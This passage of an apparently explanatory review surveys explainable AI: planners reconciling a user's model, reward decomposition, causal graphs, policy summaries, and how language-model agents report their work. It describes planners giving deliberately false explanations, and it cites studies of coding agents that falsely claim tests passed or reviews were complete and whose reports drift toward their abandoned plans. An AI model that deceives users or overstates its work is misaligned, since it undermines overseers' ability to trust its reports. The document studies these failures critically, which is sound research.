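If these were the three options on a single map, the right choice would depend on the cost of a correction. The robot should take its best route if a correction costs less than 2 units of plan cost, the balanced route if it costs between 2 and 7.5, and the explicable route if it costs more. A poor radio link or a commander with no time to listen would raise the cost of a correction.

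A system can sometimes correct the user's picture of the world without explaining anything, because the user learns from watching it act. If the commander sees the robot go through a corridor marked as blocked, the commander will work out that the corridor is open. The book describes planners that treat explaining as an action like any other and take into account what the user learns by watching.

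### Do people explain this way, and does it help them?

The book summarises two studies, and the 2018 paper gives the figures. In one study, Chakraborti and colleagues put students in the robot's place. For each of 12 plans, participants saw the true map, the plan and a teammate's outdated map, and had to mark up the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. The 12 people who could write as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten, told to use as little information as necessary, mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

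Sreedharan and colleagues take this as a sign that people often work out such explanations naturally, but they had told the second group to make the plan optimal on the teammate's map with as little information as possible, which is the definition of a minimally complete explanation in everyday words. The study shows that the students could follow this definition, but not that they would have chosen it themselves. Many in the first group added notes in their own words, and they were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary. Some participants compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives, much as contrastive replanning does.

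In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They looked at robot plans on 12 maps and decided whether each plan was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation, and they could also pass. Those who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

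After a complete explanation, however, the correct answer was always "optimal", so anyone who took an explanation as a sign of a good plan would always have been right. Plan patch explanations are a better test, because on some maps they could only show that the plan would work. People generally answered correctly on those maps too, which suggests that they examined the corrections. The paper's counts don't quite add up, though, since 27 people and 12 maps make 324 cases, but the figures on how often people asked for explanations come from 447.

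People asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, as the theory predicts, but they still asked about a third of the time, even though these plans were already optimal on their own maps and there was nothing to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking whether a route was the best one. The method assumes that users recognise an optimal plan when they have the right facts. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't perfectly rational, and suggest simplifying the model or showing a specific worse plan for comparison.

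How the system presents a correction also matters. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 200 people recruited online, who worked on a puzzle about moving a package between cities by truck and aeroplane. The researchers first taught them something false, either that planes could land anywhere or that the package started in a different place. Participants made a plan on that basis, received the correction, answered seven questions about it and tried to repair their plan. One group got the correction only as text, and the other also got diagrams of the plan and the map. The researchers analysed results from 169 people, after excluding 30 who hadn't made a valid first plan and one who had failed the attention checks.

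| | With diagrams (86 people) | Text only (83 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| Repaired the plan | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Average time to repair it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds |

Only the difference in comprehension was statistically significant. Both groups received the same corrections, so the study compares ways of presenting them and can't show whether model reconciliation works better than another kind of explanation. About a third of the participants failed to produce a working plan even after learning exactly what had been wrong, including eleven who had answered at least six of the seven questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues blame typing errors, but using a correction may also be harder than understanding it.

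### Guessing what the user believes

Kumar and colleagues knew what their participants believed because they had taught it to them. The search-and-rescue robot has a similar advantage because it can assume that the commander is still using the original floor map. Most systems have less to go on, and if they guess wrong about what the user believes, they may correct a mistake the user never made or overlook an important one.

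The group's main answer is to let the system be uncertain about what the user believes. In one example, the robot doesn't know which of four beliefs the commander holds, two about paths and two about the robot's hands. That leaves 16 (2⁴) possible models of the commander. A conformant explanation is a set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in every possible model.

Instead of checking all 16 models, the program builds two. In one, every uncertain point makes the task as easy as possible, and in the other, as hard as possible. If no plan beats the robot's in the easiest model, none can beat it in a harder one. If the robot's plan works in the hardest model, it works in all of them. A plan that passes both tests therefore needs no further checks.

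The disadvantage is that users hear things they already know. In the example, the commander already believed one of the three corrections. The robot can avoid this by asking first. If the commander says they already know that a certain path has collapsed, the robot may not need to explain anything.

When a system knows almost nothing about the user, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that it assume the user has a much simpler version of its own model, or even an empty one. The user then names an alternative, and the system adds only the details needed to rule it out. Another option is to ask similar users which steps make sense after which messages, and train a program to predict their answers.

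*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether a language model can stand in for the user. The researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether an observer would find a robot's behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately obscure in 20 situations. The models did well on plain descriptions but failed when the researchers made changes that should not have affected the answer. These were 2023 models, so the result doesn't settle how well a current one would do.

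The system's own model may also be wrong. RADAR, a planning assistant described in the book, lets the user reject a correction. In a firefighting exercise, RADAR explained its plan by saying that a fire chief must be alerted before rescuers or big engines are deployed. The commander accepted this for rescuers but not for engines, so RADAR changed its model and planned again.

Explaining a plan to several users with different beliefs is much like explaining it to one user whose beliefs are uncertain. The program merges the users' models, treating what they all believe as certain and what only some believe as possible, then looks for one explanation that works for everyone. In an example from *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a robot has to meet a colleague inside the building while a commander follows from outside. Three corrections explain the route to both people, though the commander already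 knows one of them. Separate explanations would be shorter, but they could contradict each other and confuse a team that relies on a shared picture. A later version of RADAR merges the models this way, then shows each user only the corrections that are new to that person and not private to someone else.

### Corrections that aren't true

The search considers only corrections that agree with the system's own model because its designers restricted it that way. Without that restriction, the same program could look for any change to the user's beliefs that makes the plan seem best, true or not, and a false one may be shorter. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a rescuer whose teammate asks why they are taking a roundabout route through a damaged building. To answer honestly, the rescuer has to list several piles of rubble. The rescuer could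 instead falsely claim that a certain door is blocked, which would explain the route in one sentence.

They asked 147 people online what they thought of such behaviour. Of these, 49 considered a human misleading another human, 50 a robot misleading a human, and 48 a human misleading a robot. People were fairly receptive to the false explanation, and about 60% approved when it misled a robot. Approval fell when the teammate was likely to find out, unless that teammate was a robot.

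The book cites this survey as evidence that lay people are open to deception that benefits the team, but this understates how divided they were. Across all the scenarios, which also included other ways of manipulating a teammate, most people either approved or disapproved, and few were in between. When asked about the false explanation, people were also told that it served its purpose more effectively, which nobody could guarantee in practice.

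Sreedharan and colleagues leave the ethics aside and offer practical reasons for caution. A program that may lie has many more possible corrections to search through, so telling the truth may be easier. The robot may also be mistaken about what is best for the team, and people may forgive a lie that goes wrong less readily than an honest error. These are reasons not to build such a system, but they would not help a user who is already relying on one. The commander needs the robot's corrections precisely because the robot has seen parts of the building that the commander hasn't, so the commander has little chance of spotting a false one. (How deceptive explanations affect people's decisions is a matter for experiments.)

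The lie in the rescue example wasn't necessary. The survey also included a true summary of about the same length, that the left and right blocks don't connect in the upper part of the map. Only 15% of those judging two human teammates objected to it. According to the questionnaire, the rescuer had not used this fact when planning, so the summary justifies the route without describing how the rescuer chose it.

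Even true corrections can leave a user with false beliefs. After the minimally complete explanation, the commander in the corridor example still thinks that the north door is locked. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call this lying by omission, since the explanation is kept short partly by relying on the user's remaining mistakes. *Truthful AI* (2021), which discusses beneficial falsehoods more generally, recommends caveats for simplified statements and consistent refusals to comment on matters a system should keep private. The robot could add the caveat that the commander's map has other errors that don't affect this route.

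## How can a system explain behaviour it learned, when it has no written plan?

Planning programs can explain their choices because they work from a written description of the task, which they can search and alter. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such description. It learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward after each action and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run, which produces a policy rather than a plan. Baier and colleagues note that very little work has applied model reconciliation to such agents, and researchers have mostly explained them in other ways.

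### Why there are no steps to recite

Suppose SAM had learned to get its owner home this way. At each moment its neural network would take in the hour, the weather and the bank balance, and produce a number called a Q-value for each available action. The Q-value predicts the total reward SAM will collect if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. Q(s, a) is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the successive rewards after taking action a in situation s, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. SAM takes the action with the highest Q-value, so if buying a ticket has a Q-value of 15 and suggesting a walk has one of 13, it buys the ticket.

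The ticket scores 15 because of the bus ride that follows, but the ride doesn't appear in the calculation because training has combined all the later rewards into one number. SAM doesn't choose to board until the bus arrives and boarding gets the highest score. It also can't look up the link between the ticket and the ride, because it never stored the fact that buses require tickets. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites a description of learned systems as programs without source code, which means that a developer has no line of code to inspect.

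One way to explain learned behaviour is to make the policy readable. Baier and colleagues list methods that summarise a policy as rules or as a finite-state machine, and others that train the agent to produce a readable program from the start. But Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) point out in *SySLLM* that a simplified copy of the policy, such as a decision tree, involves a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

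### Splitting the reward into named parts

The reward is often a sum of parts, one for each thing the designers care about. When an agent in a racing game swerves, a single Q-value can't show whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, proposes that designers report each part of the reward to the agent separately. The agent then learns one Q-value per part and chooses actions by their total. For SAM, the Q-values might look like this (the numbers are invented).

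| Predicted reward | Buy a ticket | Suggest walking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting home sooner | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Staying dry | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Exercise | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Money | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | +2 |

The last column explains why SAM bought a ticket rather than suggesting a walk. Some agents have more than ten kinds of reward, however, so Juozapaitis and colleagues reduce the column to a "minimal sufficient explanation":

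1. Add up the points against the ticket, which come to 7. Then add up its advantages, largest first, until they exceed 7. Getting home sooner (5) isn't enough, but adding staying dry brings the sum to 8.
2. Find the disadvantages that made both advantages necessary. Without staying dry, the ticket would have had only 5 points in its favour, so add up the disadvantages, largest first, until they exceed 5. The lost exercise (6) is enough by itself.

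The explanation is then that getting home sooner and staying dry outweighed the lost exercise. Safety and money drop out.

Reward decomposition describes the predictions that the agent compares when it chooses, so it comes close to the mechanism behind the choice. It shows the agent's priorities, but not how an action leads to the expected result. The predictions may also be wrong. An earlier training method updated the prediction for each part of the reward as if the agent would pursue only that part from then on. In a small grid world, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent trained this way stood below a treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the prediction for the "gold" part included gold that the agent never went to collect. The predictions correctly explained the agent's choice but were wrong about what it would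 collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part assuming the agent will take the best action overall. They proved that this leads to the correct values if the agent can store a separate value for each situation and action.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the method on 124 people at a university who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets each turn. On 14 turns, they predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group also saw bars showing the parts of the reward the agent predicted, a second saw saliency maps (images that highlight the parts of the input that mattered most), a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

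People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. The eight participants who noticed that the agent was "paranoid" had all seen the bars. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training. But no group got better at predicting the agent during the session. On three turns, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some people with both tried to take everything into account, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

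The bars may be more useful to developers. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that almost every decision depended on "shaping" rewards, extra points given only to guide learning, while the penalty for crashing had little effect. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, in which one network picks the actions and another, the critic, predicts the reward and guides the first network's training. For these agents, the split values describe what shaped the policy, not how it calculates each action.

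### Tracing an action to its goals

Bars show how much reward an agent expects but not how its action should lead to that reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a causal graph to show this link. The agent plays a cut-down version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The researchers draw the graph by hand, with arrows from causes to effects, each labelled with the action involved. In the graph, supply depots and barracks both lead to more army units, which lead to more destroyed enemy units and buildings. The program then estimates the strength of each effect from records of the agent's play.

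The program answers "Why did you build a supply depot?" by following the arrows from that action to the rewards at the end. If the chain is long, it keeps only the first and last links. It answers "Why not build barracks?" by working out when barracks would have been the better choice and comparing those conditions with the current situation. In the paper's example, barracks would make sense with three supply depots, but the agent has only one. Everything else is the same, so the answer is that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

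These explanations describe how actions affect the game, and they rely on the assumption that the agent acts sensibly given those effects. If an agent built supply depots at random, the explanation would be much the same, because the arrows from depots to destroyed buildings would still be there. Madumal and colleagues did test whether their model could predict the agent's next action. With the simplest equations, it was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose movements vary continuously.

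They also ran an experiment with 120 people recruited online, divided equally among four conditions. Participants watched clips of the agent playing, and those in the explanation groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. Everyone then made eight predictions about the agent's next move, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| What participants received | Mean score out of 16 |
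|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| The variables an action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

The plain causal explanations did significantly better than the last two conditions. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, people who received these explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people who only saw the video. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it wasn't a trustworthy StarCraft player.

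The main practical limitation was that the graph had to be drawn by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns the graph's structure from data instead. The newest version, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), also stops attaching arrows to actions. In a game where each side controls many units, an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" only repeats what anyone watching can see.

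Zhang and colleagues ask experts to choose meaningful quantities, such as how many barracks each side has. For every pair of quantities, the program estimates how a change in one would affect the other if the rest stayed the same. It draws an arrow only if the middle 95% of its estimates are all positive or all negative. In one chain it found, more blue barracks lead to more blue long-range units, which lead to fewer red heavy units. The experts must include every relevant quantity, because omitting one could produce a false arrow.

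Zhang and colleagues say their graphs are stand-ins for the policy's behaviour and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning. They tested the graphs on eight experienced players of strategy games, who had to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct with a graph and four of eight without one, although players in that condition could look back at earlier positions and see how much each feature had contributed. The researchers call this evidence exploratory. What happens in the game also depends on both sides, so a correct prediction doesn't necessarily show that the player understood the agent.

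### Showing selected moments

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent may care less about a single action than about how it usually behaves. Nobody can watch thousands of hours of driving, so a policy summary shows a few short clips. Amir and Amir's *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018) picks situations where the choice of action matters most, measured as the Q-value (expected future reward) of the best action minus that of the worst. If a driving agent's best action on an empty road has a Q-value of 50 and its worst has 48, the difference is 2. If the values are 50 and −10 when another car cuts in, the difference is 60, and that moment goes into the summary. People judged agents' abilities more accurately from these summaries than from baseline ones, and more accurately still when the program avoided showing similar situations.

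A summary shows what the agent does, but the viewer has to work out why. Because the agent's own predictions determine which moments count as important, a summary can hide the agent's blind spots. If a driving agent had never learned to take cyclists into account, it would predict about the same reward for any action near one, so the summary would leave those moments out. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may also produce similar summaries, because they may behave alike in the most important situations.

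*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared selected moments with randomly sampled ones, each with and without reward bars. After screening, 127 participants remained for a driving game and 159 for Pacman. They had to work out what each agent prioritised, for example whether a Pacman agent favoured eating power pills or ghosts. Without bars, the selected moments helped in Pacman but not in the driving game. The bars helped in both games, and with them, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

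Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured the bars, because its questions were about the priorities that the bars display. They also describe the bars as reflecting the agents' true decision-making, but they trained the agents with the same kind of separate updates that had sent the grid-world agent into a wall. The bars therefore showed the numbers behind each choice, but not necessarily the rewards the agent would go on to collect.

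Recent work tries to leave viewers less to interpret. Admoni and colleagues convert an agent's observations and actions into text, record 50 rounds of play, and use a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) to summarise the patterns. According to the summary for one agent that had to unlock a door, the agent turned towards the nearest key or door once it had found one. Participants preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS videos, and were as good or better at identifying which agent a summary described. Because the language model is given only the log, its summaries can describe regularities in the behaviour but not what produced them, and some of those regularities may be invented. Admoni and colleagues compared the summaries with those of six experts and found no significant inventions.

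Other researchers have extended summaries to teams of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how agents coordinated their tasks, and did better with the new summaries than with a baseline. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes an approach more like classroom teaching, in which demonstrations gradually become harder and extra lessons correct misconceptions. Researchers use demonstrations because people have found numerical rewards and costs overwhelming when a policy is complex.

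### Saying what a person might have said

The easiest explanation to read is a sentence in ordinary language. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a neural network to write such sentences for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. They had 60 people play a version that paused after each move so they could explain it aloud. Software transcribed the speech, and players could correct the text. This produced more than 2,000 explained moves. The network learned to turn the state of the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives into a sentence like those the players had spoken. One version of the network took only the area around the frog as input, and another took the whole board.

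Ehsan and colleagues use "rationale" to mean a justification of the agent's action modelled on human reasoning. They state that rationales don't necessarily reveal how the agent really decided, that the method gives up this accuracy for speed, and that users who need a deeper account may need other tools as well. Their claim that rationales still provide insight into why the agent acted is harder to defend. The network that generates the rationales never receives the agent's Q-values or anything else about how it chose, so any two agents that make the same move in the same position get the same rationale. If one agent moved left to avoid a truck and the other only because it had learned a habit of moving left, both might appear to be avoiding the truck. The rationale describes the position, the move and what a human player might have said.

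In the first of two user studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and one that the researchers had chosen as the best human explanation. Participants rated how human each rationale sounded, how well it justified the move, how much it helped them understand the move, and how confident it made them in the frog's ability. On average, the network's rationales scored above the random ones and below the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues admit that random explanations are a weak baseline. The moves in the videos also came from human players, so the ratings can't show whether the rationales would match a learned policy.

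In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions of the network. The one that saw the whole board produced longer explanations that seemed to look further ahead, and 48 people said it gave them more confidence, against 15 for the other. Participants also preferred it, by 46 to 17, for a robot that had just made a mistake. One said the fuller account would let them "fix a problem within that reasoning". But the network had learned that reasoning from the 60 people who played Frogger, so finding a flaw in it would not show what to fix in the robot.

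## How can a language-model agent report what it did and why?

The network that wrote rationales for Frogger had no connection to whatever chose the frog's moves. In an agent built on a large language model, the same model usually chooses the actions and explains them. This makes explanations easy to produce, but they are not necessarily accurate.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act. Suppose SAM's developers rebuilt the assistant this way. The software sends the model the owner's request and a list of tools, such as a timetable search and a ticket shop. The model replies with a tool call, for example a search for buses home after 17:00. The software runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the model writes a final message to the owner. The agent's execution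 trace is the whole sequence of requests, messages and tool executions, which *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a paper presenting a database for storing such runs, calls a trajectory.

Such a trace includes whatever the model wrote along the way, so it holds more than a list of moves in a game. But *AgentTrails* (2026) notes that traces rarely record which step depended on which. A program can partly infer this from values that reappear. If the timetable search returned "bus 12" and SAM then bought a ticket for bus 12, the purchase probably depended on the search. A conventional planner doesn't need this inference because its description of the task already contains such links.

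The owner can get an explanation at two points: a plan to approve before SAM acts, and a report afterwards.

### Approving a plan before anything happens

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system for agents that use a web browser. The system shows the user a list of planned steps, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. The agent starts only after the user accepts the plan. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a document that a scientist and an agent work through together.

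*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws the plan as a graph to show what each step needs from the others, which a list doesn't show. Each box contains a subtask, its inputs and outputs, and the agent that will do it, which specialises in code, maths, web search or common sense. Arrows show which results feed into which boxes. If the question is how far apart two athletes' birthplaces are, the graph has two boxes for looking up the birthplaces, with arrows to a third for calculating the distance. A user who notices a missing arrow can fix the plan before running it.

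Users can change a plan in four ways. They can comment on the whole plan and let the model rewrite it, or comment on just a selected part. They can also edit boxes and arrows by hand, or have the model merge several boxes or split one.

He and colleagues tested AMBIPOM on 13 people from one research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily. Each person repaired plans for eight questions, four with the full system and four with a version that offered only whole-plan comments and basic editing by hand. The extra features reduced effort, but people produced slightly better plans without them. Ten of the 13 preferred to inspect and correct a plan before running it, while the other three ran it early to see what failed. In 169 of the 178 comments they typed, participants told the model what to change, and in the other nine they described a problem for it to solve.

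A separate test suggests that commenting on only part of a plan was riskier than commenting on the whole plan, although participants worried that with whole-plan comments the model might spoil parts that were already right. He and colleagues damaged correct plans in known ways and gave them to the model with comments explaining how to repair them. On maths problems, the repaired plans produced the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but 54.5% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. When the damage was a missing step, the figures were 86% and 12.8%. Rewriting one part left the rest untouched, as users wanted, but the model couldn't see what the rest needed. However, the comments in this test were precise, and a user who can't say exactly what is wrong may get worse results from a full rewrite. The system also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

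The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, and participants checked less as they got tired. Early on, they examined intermediate results carefully, but later they accepted results that looked plausible. An approval step gives little protection if the user has stopped reading the plans. (Experiments have also tested how approving plans affects people's trust in an agent.)

A well-constructed plan can still be wrong if the model has misunderstood what the user wants. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore shows users a graph of their own reasoning, as the model understands it. The boxes contain beliefs, constraints, preferences and facts, and the arrows show how one affects another. For example, someone planning a trip might say that they usually prefer affordable options but would pay more for verified reviews. The graph can record that the second preference sometimes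 overrides the first, which a simple list would miss. Users can also correct the graph, whereas people in model reconciliation couldn't normally see the robot's estimate of their beliefs. One participant changed an arrow from "constraint" to "support" and felt that the system then understood them better.

Twelve experienced users of language models tried CogInstrument and an ordinary chat interface with the same underlying model. They planned trips, or a fitness routine and a study schedule, and partway through each task a researcher introduced three conflicting constraints. On a 17-item questionnaire, CogInstrument's average rating was 5.80 out of 7, compared with 3.34 for the chat. But Wang and colleagues had written the questionnaire around their system's aims. Participants rated, for instance, how well they could see the dependencies among their ideas, which only CogInstrument displayed.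 A standard usability questionnaire showed no difference, and participants found CogInstrument more mentally demanding. The study did not measure whether the plans were better or whether CogInstrument's graphs captured people's reasoning correctly.

Even if the user approves a good plan, the agent may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a design in which one component writes a plan and passes it to another, but nothing forces the second component to follow it. In Magentic-UI, the plan shown on the screen also differs from the agent's internal version.

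Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how far coding agents departed from their stated plans, using recordings of developers doing their own work. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a log to compare it with, the agents left out 27.7% of the planned steps on average. This isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent may discover that a step is unnecessary, and developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had strayed further from its plan. But someone who approved the plan will need a later report to find out what changed.

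### What agents write about their own work

Developers seldom watch an agent's log while the agent works, according to the interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They mostly review the results afterwards, so they depend heavily on the agent's final message.

In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, an agent typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them, and the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Omissions are not a problem in themselves, because a summary has to be selective. The researchers also sorted planned steps, actions and claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared the sequences. When an agent had followed its plan, its report matched its actions well. But the further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead, which is more worrying than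 the omissions. The measure is coarse because each report contains so few claims, but the trend was strong (a correlation of 0.55).

Some claims had no basis in the log. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had taken back after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the update the user wanted was still missing.

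Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review. A program then checked which files the agent had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only there. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. The final reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

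- 52.8% claimed that the review was complete.
- 27.5% did not mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted it.

A false claim of completeness could hide problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The researchers chose demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so such claims will be less common in easier work.

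Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents on building and improving other agents. Nine of their reports conflicted with the records, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

Users could read the trace instead, but this is hard work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, which describes each action in words and adds summaries. Participants found the descriptions long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One person read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Shorter summaries made traces easier to read but could hide mistakes in individual steps. In a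 later study, 12 people used a redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their final judgements were no more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

### Building an explanation from the log

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a way to produce a short account without relying on the agent's own summary. Their method uses a language model for some steps and ordinary code for others:

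1. **Sort the log.** A program turns it into a standard sequence of steps. It separates text from the agent, including its notes and what it typed into tools, from the results that the tools returned.
2. **Split the goal.** A language model divides the user's request into requirements that can each be checked separately.
3. **Record behaviour and evidence.** For each step and requirement, the model answers three questions. Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as met? Does the agent's own text support that? Do the tool results support it? Every "yes" must point to a specific place in the log.
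4. **Check the pointers.** A program throws out any "yes" whose pointer leads to nothing or to the wrong kind of material.
5. **Label the result.** A fixed rule turns the three answers into one of eight labels.
6. **Write the narrative.** A language model describes the run in ordinary language. It receives only the structured report from the earlier steps, with instructions to add nothing.

| Next action treats the requirement as met | Agent's own text supports it | Tool results support it | Label |
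|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | fully grounded |
| yes | yes | no | self grounded |
| yes | no | yes | externally grounded |
| no | no | no | genuine gap |
| yes | no | no | ungrounded |
| no | yes | no | missed internal evidence |
| no | no | yes | missed external evidence |
| no | yes | yes | missed recognition |

The agent's behaviour matches the evidence in the first four rows but not in the last four. A "genuine gap" counts as a match because an agent with no evidence is right to treat a requirement as unmet.

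Suppose SAM's owner asks for a ticket for a bus that gets home by six. The request has three requirements: the bus must go to the owner's stop, it must arrive by 18:00, and SAM must buy a ticket for it. SAM searches for buses to that stop and finds a number 12 that leaves at 17:10. The timetable gives no arrival time. SAM buys a ticket for the number 12.

To label the arrival requirement after the search, the method examines SAM's next action, which is to buy the ticket. That action treats the requirement as met, so the first answer is yes, with a pointer to the purchase. The second answer is no because SAM wrote nothing about the arrival time, and the third is no because the timetable gave only the departure time. The rule therefore labels the requirement "ungrounded", and the owner can read in the narrative that SAM bought the ticket without finding out when the bus arrives. The destination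 is "externally grounded" because the timetable showed that the bus stops there.

An ungrounded requirement may still be met. The bus may well arrive at 17:40. The label means only that SAM had no recorded basis for assuming so, which is useful for the owner to know before walking to the stop.

The "self grounded" label needs more caution because it counts the agent's own text as evidence. If SAM had written "the ride takes half an hour" before buying the ticket, the arrival requirement would have moved from the mismatches to the rows where behaviour and evidence agree, even if SAM had made up the half hour. The label does at least show that no tool result supported the assumption.

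Such a report is similar in content to a BDI explanation, but this method has to infer the agent's beliefs from its actions.

### How much the extra steps help

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from three differently built agents that answered questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. The questions came from GAIA and HotpotQA, two standard collections whose questions usually take several steps to answer. To see whether the method's extra steps were worthwhile, the researchers compared it with two shortcuts. In one, a language model filled in the whole structured report at once, and in the other, it wrote a narrative directly from the log. All three versions used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

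The full method produced a narrative for every trace. Direct prompting failed on 99 of them, even with up to 20 attempts each. Some of those 99 traces were too long for the free version of the model, so a higher length limit would have prevented some failures.

To measure the accuracy of the structured reports, human annotators filled in the same kind of report by hand for 32 traces. The score was the share of their entries that the program reproduced:

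score = entries that match the human report ÷ all entries in the human report.

The full method scored 0.816 on average, and the model that filled in the report at once scored 0.061. Each entry covered one requirement at one step and counted as wrong if any part differed from the human version, including the pointer to the evidence. Such strict scoring exaggerates differences. If every entry had five independent parts, a program that got each part right 96% of the time would score about 0.82, while one that got each part right 57% of the time would score about 0.06. The model that filled in the report at once still did much worse, but its low score doesn't mean 94% of what it wrote was false.

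The annotators used categories that Vineis and colleagues had designed, so the score measures how well a program applies those categories, not whether they cover what users want to know. The method scored 0.904 on one agent's traces but only 0.644 on another's, which consisted mainly of the agent's reasoning and contained no explicit calls to outside tools.

On 26 traces, human evaluators could compare a narrative from the full method with one from direct prompting. They judged 46% of the directly prompted narratives outright unfaithful to the log, and none of those from the full method. Yet they rated 73% of the directly prompted narratives positively for completeness. A narrative can apparently cover the important parts of a run and still misdescribe them, and a user who never opens the log could not tell.

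When the final step worked from the report that the model had filled in all at once, evaluators rated 87% of the narratives positively for language and 48% for completeness. With the full method, both figures were 94%. Constructing the report carefully therefore mainly improved the narratives' content rather than their readability.

### Language models as judges

People can't read hundreds of long logs, so researchers often ask another language model to rate explanations. Vineis and colleagues first compared such a judge with their human evaluators. Of the 23 directly prompted narratives that both had rated, the model rated 83% positively overall, while humans rated only 22% positively. The model identified just three of the 18 narratives that humans considered poor. The ratings were much closer for narratives from the full method, with 91% rated positively by the model and 97% by humans.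 Because the model was so lenient, its ratings made direct prompting look almost as good as the full method.
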